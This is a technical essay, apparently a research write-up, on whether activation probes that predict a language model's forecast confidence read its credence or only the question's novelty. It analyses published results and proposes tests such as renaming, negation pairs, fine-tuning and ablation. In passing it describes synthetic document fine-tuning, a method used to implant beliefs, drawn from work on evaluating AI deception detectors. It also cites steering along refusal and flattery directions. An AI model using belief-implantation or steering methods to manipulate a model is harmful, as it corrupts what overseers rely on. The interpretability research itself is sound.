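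Familiarity could supply more. The model's overall accuracy was 37%. If half of the questions were about familiar subjects, the two-group formula implies that the model would have to get 61% of those right and 13% of the rest for a familiarity detector to reach 0.76. That is a very large gap, though a probe that read finer degrees of familiarity could reach the same score with a smaller one. Nobody has published the model's accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar subjects in this dataset, so familiarity remains a possible explanation.

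The news articles provide another possible signal. The forecaster was right about 90% of the time when an article mentioned the correct answer, against 30% otherwise. An overall accuracy of 37% implies that about 12% of the questions had such an article. A detector that used only this distinction would have an AUROC of about 0.63. A probe has no access to the correct answer, but it could detect that an article names an obvious candidate. This signal is neither novelty nor quite credence, although a model that forecasts sensibly would become more confident when given such an article.

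Some evidence also suggests that the model has made a forecast by the end of the prompt. Sarfati and colleagues made the larger Eternis-Forecaster 32B answer without reasoning. On 67% of the test questions, its answer matched the one it most often gave after reasoning. Its average stated confidence in each question was also nearly the same either way, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

They then measured how widely the 32B model spread its probability over possible answers before reasoning. They took its eight most probable answers, rescaled their probabilities *pᵢ* to sum to 1, and calculated the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. After reasoning, the model was right on 56% of questions in the lowest-entropy third, 39% in the middle third, and 13% in the highest third.

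Those rates imply that knowing only which third a question falls in would give an AUROC of about 0.71. So a rough summary of the 32B model's answer probabilities does almost as well as the probe did on the 8B model, without reading any activations. If the same is true of the 8B model, the credence explanation can account for the probe's score without a hidden source of information. However, the entropy may itself be higher for unfamiliar subjects, and the comparison is between two different models.

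### Changing the articles while keeping the question

The best evidence against the novelty explanation comes from an experiment where Sarfati and colleagues changed the articles in a prompt but kept the question the same. They removed one article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions, which gave 1,303 comparisons with the original prompts. For 489 questions, they instead added a misleading article written by Claude Sonnet. Each time, they measured how far the 8B model's stated probability and the probe's output moved.

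Across all 1,792 cases, the size of the probe's movement had a Spearman correlation of 0.565 with the size of the stated probability's movement. The two moved in the same direction 83.6% of the time. The question's date and wording were identical in both prompts, so a probe that read only those would not have moved. At least this simple form of the novelty explanation is therefore wrong.

Changes in the model's written reasoning tracked changes in its stated probability much less closely, with a correlation of 0.215 when articles were removed. In 107 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 0.05 without changing the reasoning beyond ordinary variation. The probe still moved in the same direction as the stated probability in 78.5% of these cases, so it wasn't just reading what the model had written.

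But the two headline figures combine removals with additions, which can inflate them just as mixing periods inflates an AUROC. Suppose removing an article lowers the stated probability in 80% of cases and adding one raises it in 90% (these percentages are invented, and the study doesn't report the real ones). A probe whose output rose with the number of articles would then match the direction in 83% of the 1,792 cases. If additions also moved the forecasts further than removals did, a probe that reacted more strongly to any added article would show a correlation in size. Reporting removals and additions separately, and comparing each result with the most common direction in that group, would show how much of the agreement is specific to the particular article.

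The articles also change how familiar the text is. Chandak and colleagues' retrieval system uses articles published up to a month before a question resolves, so most of the articles for the test questions contain news that wasn't in Qwen3's training data. Removing one leaves less unfamiliar text in the prompt, which should raise the confidence reading of a simple novelty detector, whereas the model's own confidence should fall because it has less evidence. A subtler detector might respond to how much information the model has about the subject by the end of the prompt, including from the articles. Its reading would fall along with the model's confidence, so the experiment can't rule it out. Replacing an article with an equally new one that supports a different answer would be a better test.

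The misleading articles could also separate credence from correctness. On 81.2% of the questions, the model accepted the false article and openly cited it. If a probe tracked whether the answer was right, its score should have dropped on those questions. If the score rose with the model's stated confidence, the probe was following the model's own judgement, as Lu's correctness direction did on maths and film questions. Pooled figures can't show which happened.

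The probe probably responds to the written reasoning as well as to the model's credence. Sarfati and colleagues paired cases in which the reasoning hadn't changed with cases in which it had, matching them on how far the stated probability moved. The probe moved by 0.065 on average when the reasoning was unchanged and by 0.088 when it had changed. A probe that read only credence should have moved equally far in both.

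These results come from an attention probe at layer 20 with an AUROC of 0.747, while the calibration results come from the covariance probe at layer 21. The two probes probably rely on similar information, but nobody has shown that the well-calibrated probe also follows changes in the evidence.

### The 2023 uncertainty probe and its test set

An earlier study from 2023, *Does It Know?*, proposed a probe that sorts statements into true, false and uncertain. It extended contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a model believes without telling the probe which statements are true. CCS takes pairs of opposite statements, such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the two, it minimises

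(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. A pure familiarity detector gives both statements the same output *q* because they are about the same subject, so the sum of the two terms, (2q − 1)² + q², can't go below 0.2. A probe that perfectly separated truth from falsehood would reach 0.

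The new "uncertain" class loses this protection. If a model is unsure of a statement, it is also unsure of its negation, so both should go into that class. Familiarity behaves the same way, because adding "not" to a statement doesn't change how familiar it is.

The researchers improved accuracy across several models and tasks by discarding answers the probe classed as uncertain, but a familiarity signal could produce the same improvement.

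To test the probe, *Does It Know?* introduced Temporally Measured Events (TYMES), a dataset of dated true and falsified facts from several years of news articles. Researchers can compare the dates with a model's training cutoff to select facts from after the cutoff. Such facts were an early version of today's post-cutoff questions.

If every post-cutoff fact is labelled uncertain, a probe that detects only novelty gets a perfect score. For example, a model whose training ended in 2023 should be almost certain that the winner of the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics finished in under eleven seconds. A probe that read the model's credence would answer "true" and be marked wrong, while a probe that read only the date would answer "uncertain" and be marked right. The dated facts would still be useful if each were labelled with the model's own confidence instead.

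Later work also casts doubt on CCS itself. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) proves that the CCS objective does not specifically favour knowledge, and gives controlled examples in which CCS finds some other feature. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) reports that CCS probes trained on nine datasets from 30 random starting points did not reliably reach a good solution on every dataset. A probe trained without labels can settle on whichever feature best fits its objective, and for an uncertain class that feature might well be novelty.

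### Training a probe on the model's own forecasts

Most confidence probes are trained on outcomes, so they can rely on novelty, which helps to predict outcomes. Using the model's own forecast as the label would weaken this shortcut. Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) trained probes this way on series of numbers in *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*. They gave Llama-2-7B each series as text and sampled 100 predictions of the next number. They then trained the probes to predict the distribution of those samples, using only activations from before the model wrote anything.

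The probe gives seven quantiles, from 2.5% to 97.5%. The 95% quantile, for example, is the value that 95% of the samples fall below. If *q* is the probe's output for the quantile τ and *y* is one of the model's samples, the loss is

max(τ(y − q), (1 − τ)(q − y))

For τ = 0.95, the loss is 0.95 if the output *q* is 1 below the sample and 0.05 if it is 1 above. The average loss is lowest when 95% of the samples lie below *q*. Since the numbers range from fractions to thousands, the probe first predicts the order of magnitude and then a value on that scale.

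On artificial series, intervals meant to contain 50% of the model's samples contained between 48% and 53%, and those meant to contain 90% contained about 91%. A second type of probe predicted the average of the samples with a mean squared error of 0.006 on series between −1 and 1, compared with 0.035 for using the average of the past values and 0.087 for repeating the last value. The probe was therefore reading more than the general level of the series. A similar check on the intervals would be to predict their width from how much the past values vary.

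All these figures measure how well the probe matches the model's samples, not the true next number. If the model is overconfident, a probe that matches its samples perfectly will be overconfident too. That would be a fault in a tool for deciding which forecasts to trust, but a probe meant to recover the model's own probability should behave this way.

With these labels, detecting novelty helps a probe only if the model's forecasts change with novelty. Suppose a model makes twice as many mistakes about unfamiliar companies but is just as sure of its answers. Familiarity then predicts correctness labels but not forecast labels. If the model is less sure about unfamiliar companies, familiarity predicts both, and a researcher still needs questions on which familiarity and credence diverge to tell which one the probe reads. Piskorz and colleagues didn't face this problem, because their artificial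 series have no dates or named subjects.

The probes transferred only partly to new material. On real data such as passenger numbers and births, their 90% intervals contained 88.5% of the model's samples when the training data included series from the same collections. Coverage fell to 82.1% when those collections were new to the probe, and to 67.7% when the probe had trained only on artificial series. The researchers suspect that differences in scale are the main cause.

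Researchers can also collect forecast labels without waiting for events to resolve, because a model can forecast next year's elections today. This allows much larger training sets. Piskorz and colleagues had about 66,000 artificial series, enough to train small neural networks as probes. Kale had only 600 labeled examples in each subject and found that such networks were much worse calibrated than linear probes.

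For yes-or-no questions, the label could be the average of several probabilities the model states. A human forecast would be the wrong label for a probe because it reflects people's probabilities rather than the model's. Crowd forecasts are available for many questions, and *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) uses individual human forecasts together with outcomes for a different purpose, training a forecasting model.

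The model's stated probabilities may also contradict each other. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* reports that common confidence estimates often break the rules of probability even when they look well calibrated. Training a model to forecast doesn't necessarily fix this. Chandak and colleagues trained a forecaster from Qwen3-8B and scored how badly its probabilities conflicted on ten kinds of related questions. The average score improved from 0.031 to 0.026, but the score for an event and its opposite got worse, from 0.043 to 0.063. If a model gives an event a probability of 0.7 and its opposite 0.4, the second number implies 0.6 for the event. A reasonable label would be 0.65, halfway between 0.6 and 0.7, and the gap of 0.1 shows how closely a probe could be expected to match it.

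## Changing the question or the activations to see what moves the probe

When unfamiliarity and uncertainty are correlated in a question set, a researcher can change one and see whether the probe's output changes. This section describes five such interventions, roughly in order of the effort they take. Three need only new prompts, one needs fine-tuning, and one alters the activations while the model runs.

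Each intervention requires measuring both how far the probe's output moved and how far the model's own forecast moved. If a researcher measures only the probe, a fall in its output could mean that the probe detects unfamiliarity or that the model became less sure.

### New evidence about the same subject

The easiest test is to change the evidence while keeping the subject the same. Suppose a prompt asks whether shares in a small company, first listed after the training cutoff, will close this month above $24. The researcher changes only last month's closing price, which the prompt supplies. The forecasts below are made up.

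| Last month's close | Model's forecast of "yes" | Event probe reading credence | Correctness probe reading credence | Probe reading only novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| $22 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| $24 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| $26 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| $48 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.60 |

The correctness probe's output should fall and then rise, because the model's answer switches from "no" to "yes" as the price increases. A novelty detector's output stays flat because the company is equally unfamiliar in every row.

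A probe could also follow the table by comparing the two prices, without reading the model's forecast. Cases where the model misuses the evidence can reveal this. If a weak model still forecasts 0.5 when last month's price was $48, an event probe that reads credence should stay at 0.5, while one that compares prices should rise.

The researcher can swap one news article for another of the same date and length that names the same people but supports the opposite outcome. This keeps the amount of new text constant, unlike the removals and additions that Sarfati and colleagues tested.

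Forecasts also vary by chance. Sarfati and colleagues averaged three answers per prompt and did the same for unchanged prompts as a baseline, but three answers may be too few. If single stated probabilities had a standard deviation of 0.15, the difference between two averages of three would have a standard deviation of about 0.12, more than twice the 0.05 shift that they count as influential. Researchers can avoid much of this noise by reading the forecast from the model's token probabilities. For the 32B forecaster, one pass without reasoning reproduced the distribution of sampled immediate answers almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.982.

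### New names and dates for the same evidence

The opposite test keeps the evidence the same and changes how familiar the subject is. The researcher replaces "Microsoft" with an invented name throughout the prompt and changes nothing else. The probe's output should change if it detects novelty, but if it reads the model's credence, its output should change only as much as the model's forecast does.

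Wang, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SocietyBench*, disguised whole news stories. They replaced every named entity in five real stories, such as a conflict between the United States and Iran, and shifted all dates in a story by the same amount, up to 180 days either way, so the gaps between events stayed the same. Three language models then tried to identify the original event, and the researchers released a story only when none of them could. A last pass repaired sentences that the replacements had damaged.

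Restoring the real names and dates raised the models' average forecasting score by only 1 point on a scale where always answering 50% scores 50. Renaming can therefore help a probe test by leaving average performance almost unchanged. But individual forecasts could have moved in opposite directions and cancelled out in the average, so a researcher still has to record every forecast. A probe test also needs a model with public weights, like two of the six that Wang and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5.

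A name can be familiar to a model and also give it evidence about the answer. "Microsoft", for example, indicates a large company whose shares rarely double in a month. *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) starts from the concern that anonymizing a text removes names and figures that sometimes help a model interpret it. One method it examines replaces names with placeholders such as "FIRM_1", which are also unlike anything in an ordinary forecasting question. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) instead exchanges names of the same kind between texts. In a probe test, the names of a famous and an obscure company could be swapped so that each appears with both sets of evidence. Comparing the probe's average output for each name then cancels differences between the two sets. The companies should be of similar size and share price, because a swap could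 otherwise produce a statement such as "Microsoft closed last month at $12", which contradicts what the model has learned.

Changing the date in a question is harder. In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models the same economic statistics with different dates. In one prompt, they set the date as May 2005, supplied growth, inflation and the central bank's interest rate, asked for the rate a year later, and told the model to ignore anything it knew about the world after May 2002. In the comparison prompt, they set the forecast date far beyond the model's release. The two sets of forecasts should have matched if the models had followed the instruction, but no tested model passed.

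Moving a real event's date in the question from one side of the training cutoff to the other can change the model's forecast, partly because the training data may include the outcome. Moving the date between two points after the cutoff avoids this problem, but may barely change how unfamiliar the question is. Questions about invented companies are a compromise, because the training data can't include their outcomes on either side of the cutoff, though it may include what the wider market did.

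The researcher should change the dates in the question and articles, not just declare a new "today". Van Adrichem and colleagues found that declaring a date can change the year a model states without changing the year its verb tenses imply.

With enough edited prompts, a regression can separate the two influences:

Δprobe = a · Δforecast + b · Δfamiliarity

Δ is the change an edit causes. For a correctness probe, Δforecast is the change in the probability of the model's chosen answer. The credence explanation predicts that *a* is near 1 and *b* is near 0, while the novelty explanation predicts that *a* is near 0 and *b* is not near 0. For example, if renaming a company moves the forecast from 0.80 to 0.78 and the probe from 0.80 to 0.60, most of the probe's change must come from something other than the forecast.

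If a model's stated probability changes too little after renaming, the regression will make even a probe that reads the model's credence perfectly appear to respond directly to familiarity. Measuring the forecast in several ways, including through bets like those of Smolin and Wilder, reduces this risk.

### A question and its negation

If a probe reads the model's probability for an event, its outputs for the event and its negation should sum to 1. For example, if the model's credence that a company's shares will close above $24 is 0.3, the probe should output 0.3 for that question and 0.7 for whether they will close at or below $24. A probe that detects only unfamiliarity would output the same number for both questions, because the company, date and subject are the same.

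*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced CCS, which uses this property to find probes. Here, a researcher uses the same property to test a probe already trained on outcomes.

The obvious score is the gap |p⁺ + p⁻ − 1|, where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probe's outputs for the question and its negation. Models' own probabilities often have such a gap. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) asked models whether a label applied to a text and whether it did not, for 480 pairs of questions. The gap averaged 0.122 for the probabilities Qwen3.8-27B stated and 0.293 for those read from its first answer token. Judged by its first-token probabilities, the model rejected both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. Jev, a commercial model built to return probabilities, had a gap of 0.064, about five times what its random variation would produce.

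These were classification questions, and forecasts may behave differently. Still, a probe that reads a model's credence should reproduce its inconsistencies. If the model forecasts 0.3 for a question and 0.5 for its negation, the probe should give the same values. The tolerance for probe outputs that don't sum to 1 should therefore come from the model's own forecasts on the same pairs.

Sampling noise adds to the gap. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) allows for this with a hypothetical forecaster that estimates each probability from *n* random samples. If the estimates for an event and its negation are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.3 and n = 100, that is 0.065, so a gap of 0.1 would not be unusual.

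A novelty detector that outputs 0.45 for everything has a gap of only 0.10, smaller than Qwen's, so a small gap isn't enough to pass. Comparing many pairs is a better test. Across pairs, p⁻ falls as p⁺ rises if the probe reads credence, but both rise together if it reads novelty.

For a logistic probe, the two influences also separate neatly. Suppose novelty adds *n* to the log-odds of both outputs, while credence adds *c* to one and −*c* to the other. Then

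log-odds(p⁺) = n + c and log-odds(p⁻) = n − c

Half the difference between the two log-odds gives *c*, and half their sum gives *n*. With a credence of 0.3, *c* is −0.85. If *n* is −0.5, the probe outputs 0.21 for the statement (p⁺) and 0.59 for its negation (p⁻). Half the difference in their log-odds is −0.85, which converts back to 0.3. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) describes a simpler average, ½(p⁺ + 1 − p⁻), which equals 0.5 for any signal that negation leaves unchanged.

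A probe can give consistent answers to a question and its negation by detecting only their wording. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* points out that any two-valued feature, not just truth, should be consistent under negation. If 70% of the training questions containing "not" resolved "yes" and 30% of the others did, a probe that detects only the word "not" would output 0.7 for the question containing it and 0.3 for the other. These outputs sum to 1 for every pair, whatever the model forecasts. Using "above" and "at or below" in equal numbers, with each equally likely to be right, prevents this and avoids double negatives, which a model may misread.

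The test cannot distinguish credence from novelty when the probe predicts whether the model's own answer is right. If the model's credence in an event is 0.3, it answers "no" to the original question and "yes" to the negation, so a correctness probe that reads credence should output 0.7 both times. A novelty detector would also give the same output for both questions.

The probes of Sarfati and colleagues predict whether the model's answer is correct, so checking that their outputs for a question and its negation sum to 1 can't show whether they read probability or unfamiliarity. Converting the outputs into probabilities of "yes" doesn't help. If the researcher keeps the output when the model answers "yes" and subtracts it from 1 when the model answers "no", a novelty detector that always outputs 0.6 gives 0.6 and 0.4, because the model's answer flips when the question is negated. These sum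 to 1, so the detector passes the test without reading probability.

An alternative for such probes is to write the answer into the prompt, once as "yes" and once as "no", and read the activations after it. If the model gives the event a probability of 0.3, a credence probe should output 0.3 after "yes" and 0.7 after "no". The probe would also have to be trained on supplied answers, since the activations may differ when the model didn't generate the answer itself.

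### Fine-tuning a model to know a subject without knowing the outcome

Renaming changes the words in a prompt, so a probe may react to the new name's spelling. Keeping the prompt identical and changing the model would avoid this, but it would take more work. The experiment described next is a proposal, not a published result.

The experiment would adapt synthetic document fine-tuning. As *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) describes the method, researchers generate documents from a fictional world in which certain facts are true, then train a model on them in the hope that it will accept those facts. Here the documents would make a company familiar to the model without including anything relevant to the forecast. They could describe its offices, logo and staff canteen, but not its profits, customers or share price.

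1. Invent 200 companies and divide them at random into groups A and B.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the model on documents about group A and another on similar documents about group B.
3. Check that the names became familiar, by measuring average surprise at each name in a neutral sentence and asking about the documents' contents.
4. Give both copies the same forecasting questions, with the same evidence in the prompt.
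5. Compare each company's forecast and probe output between the copy that knows it and the copy that does not.

If the probe reads only unfamiliarity, its output should change for the companies a copy of the model has read about, even where the forecast stays the same. If it reads the model's probability, its output should change only when the forecast does. If the probe's output and the forecast rise by the same amount, the result is consistent with the model becoming more confident about familiar subjects and the probe reading that confidence.

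Each company is familiar to one copy and unfamiliar to the other, so the quirks of particular names and the general effects of fine-tuning cancel out. But the companies would score as recent on the recency scale that Krasheninnikov and colleagues found, whereas most famous subjects appear many times over a long stretch of a model's training. Further training on unrelated text would at least mean that the companies weren't the last thing the model was trained on.

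The fine-tuning can be simple. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found the same signal whether they made one pass over 20 different examples per name or repeated passes over four. The signal also appeared in Llama-3.1-8B when they trained only a small set of added weights, with probe accuracy of about 85% for the first and last stages. Artificial-looking documents may also work. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated documents on many subjects as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its beliefs.

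How well the model absorbs the documents may depend on context. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* warns that a model may treat implanted beliefs as role-play, or show them only in some contexts. A company might therefore seem familiar in a quiz but unfamiliar in a forecasting prompt, so the familiarity check should use the forecasting prompt too.

Even details that seem irrelevant can be evidence. A company with a long history and 12 offices sounds less likely to go bankrupt than one the model knows nothing about, so the model should give bankruptcy a lower probability. Fine-tuning may also shift the activations enough to make the probe unreliable. A researcher can check this by testing the same probe on unrelated questions in the original and fine-tuned models.

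If the difference in probe output between copies had a standard deviation of 0.10 across companies, its average over 200 companies would have a standard error of 0.007, so the experiment could detect a true effect of 0.02.

### Changing the activations while the model runs

The earlier erasure test changed only the probe's input. A researcher can also change the activations inside the model and let the later layers run on the altered values. This tests whether the model uses the information the probe reads.

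Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss (2026), in *When and How Long?*, give a striking example of a probe that reads something the model apparently doesn't use. They asked Gemma 2 2B questions such as how many days there are between March 15th and June 22nd, and it answered 42% correctly. A linear probe at an early layer recovered the day of the year as a point on a circle, with an R² of 0.981. They then removed the probe's two directions from the activations:

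h′ = h − UᵀUh

The rows of *U* are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the directions to remove. Removing these directions lowered accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, about as little as removing random directions did.

They also used distributed alignment search to find the directions in the same layer whose removal lowered accuracy the most. Removing two of these directions cut accuracy to 4%, and removing four cut it to 0%. Removing four random directions lowered it by 0.04 points on average.

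The angle between the probe's directions and the damaging ones, which the researchers call the readout–mediator angle, was about 88°. Almost any two small sets of directions are nearly perpendicular in a space this large. For two random planes in 2,304 dimensions, the expected angle is about arccos √(2/2304), or 88.3°, so the probe's directions were no closer to the damaging ones than chance would put them. Three other models, with up to 9 billion parameters, also lost most or all of their accuracy when the researchers removed four directions found by search.

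The collapse to 0% is weaker evidence about how the model calculates durations than it first appears. The search selected for damage, and after the removal none of the model's answers even began with a whole number, so the model may have lost the ability to recognise or answer this kind of question. But the removal didn't damage the model's performance across the board. Accuracy stayed at 100% on 80 addition questions and 80 counting questions, and fell from 37.5% to 27.5% on 80 questions about how many items remain after some are removed.

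Searches of this kind can also exaggerate a direction's effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, copied parts of a model's activations from one prompt to another. In a small Qwen model that judged film reviews, copying one learned direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. This can happen when the rest of the activation vector pushes the other way. If the learned part contributes roughly +3 and the remainder −2, the whole contributes +1. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the goal of the search. They tested copying, not removal, but their results are a good reason to compare the effect of any learned direction with the effect of copying the whole activation vector.

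Fadnavis and colleagues trained a date probe on an untrained Pythia 1.4B, and it reached an R² of 0.956. Even with random weights, the model's activations preserve enough information about the words in the prompt for a probe to predict the date. Anyone building a confidence probe can run the same check with little compute by training a second probe on a copy of the model with random weights. If the second probe predicts which answers are right nearly as well as the original, the original may be relying on the question's wording.

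If removing a confidence probe's direction changes the model's forecasts much more than removing random directions does, the model depends on something in that direction. If the forecasts don't change, that doesn't favour the novelty explanation, because the probe may still read credence accurately from a copy that later layers don't use, or later layers may rebuild what the researcher removed. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that probes could decode correctness and stated confidence even at places where altering the activations had no effect.

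The result also depends on how the direction is calculated. *a necessity check for linear safety probes*, an undated LessWrong post, compares two methods of calculating directions linked to refusal and flattery. For refusal in Gemma 2, removing the difference between average activations raised the refusal rate by 3 points instead of lowering it. After that direction was corrected for the largest source of variation within each group, removing it lowered the rate by 17 points. Steering along a direction sometimes changed behaviour even when removing it did not, so successful steering doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction.

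Several studies have found directions that do affect confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave Gemma 3 27B factual questions with four answers and an option to abstain. They took the average activations for 25 high-confidence questions and subtracted the average for 25 low-confidence ones, using only questions the model had answered correctly. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activations made the model abstain less, and subtracting it made the model abstain more. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that shifting activations along a similar direction changed stated confidence roughly in proportion to the size of the shift.

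Kumaran and colleagues' result is some evidence that models use an internal confidence signal, but the direction they used could partly reflect familiarity. They balanced the two groups for the position of the chosen answer but describe no matching on how well known the subjects were. Steering models along features for unknown entities also makes them decline to answer. The direction that governs abstention may also differ from the one a correctness probe finds. In Gemma 4, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found a cosine of −0.01 between the two, so they are almost perpendicular.

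A more useful test for a confidence probe changes familiarity at an early layer and reads the probe several layers later. If a researcher instead adds αd, a multiple of the familiarity direction d, to the same activations that a linear probe with weights w reads, the probe's log-odds change by α(w · d) regardless of what the model computes. The gap between layers allows the model to turn lower familiarity into a lower forecast. If the probe's output falls and the forecast doesn't, the probe responds to familiarity directly. The direction should come from questions that balance easy and hard cases, and the change in activations should stay within the range that ordinary prompts produce.

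### From patterns of results to verdicts

The table combines the interventions. "Familiarity changes" covers renaming, fine-tuning and pushes at an early layer. A probe "follows" the forecast if it moves in the same direction and by about the same amount. For a correctness probe, the forecast is first converted to confidence in the chosen answer. The last column applies only to event probes.

| Verdict | Evidence moves the forecast | Familiarity changes, forecast does not | Familiarity changes and moves the forecast | Question and negation |
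|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty only | Probe stays still | Probe moves | Probe moves, by an amount unrelated to the forecast | Same output twice |
| Credence only | Probe follows | Probe stays still | Does not occur for this model | Outputs match the model's two forecasts |
| Familiarity acting through credence | Probe follows | Probe stays still | Probe follows | Outputs match the model's two forecasts |
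| Mixture | Probe follows in part | Probe moves | Probe moves by a different amount from the forecast | Outputs differ, but miss a sum of 1 by more than the forecasts do |
| Undecided (any of these) | Forecast hardly moves, so there is nothing to follow | Too few such cases, or no check that familiarity changed | Probe and forecast move together, with no other results | Outputs sum to 1 but barely vary between questions |
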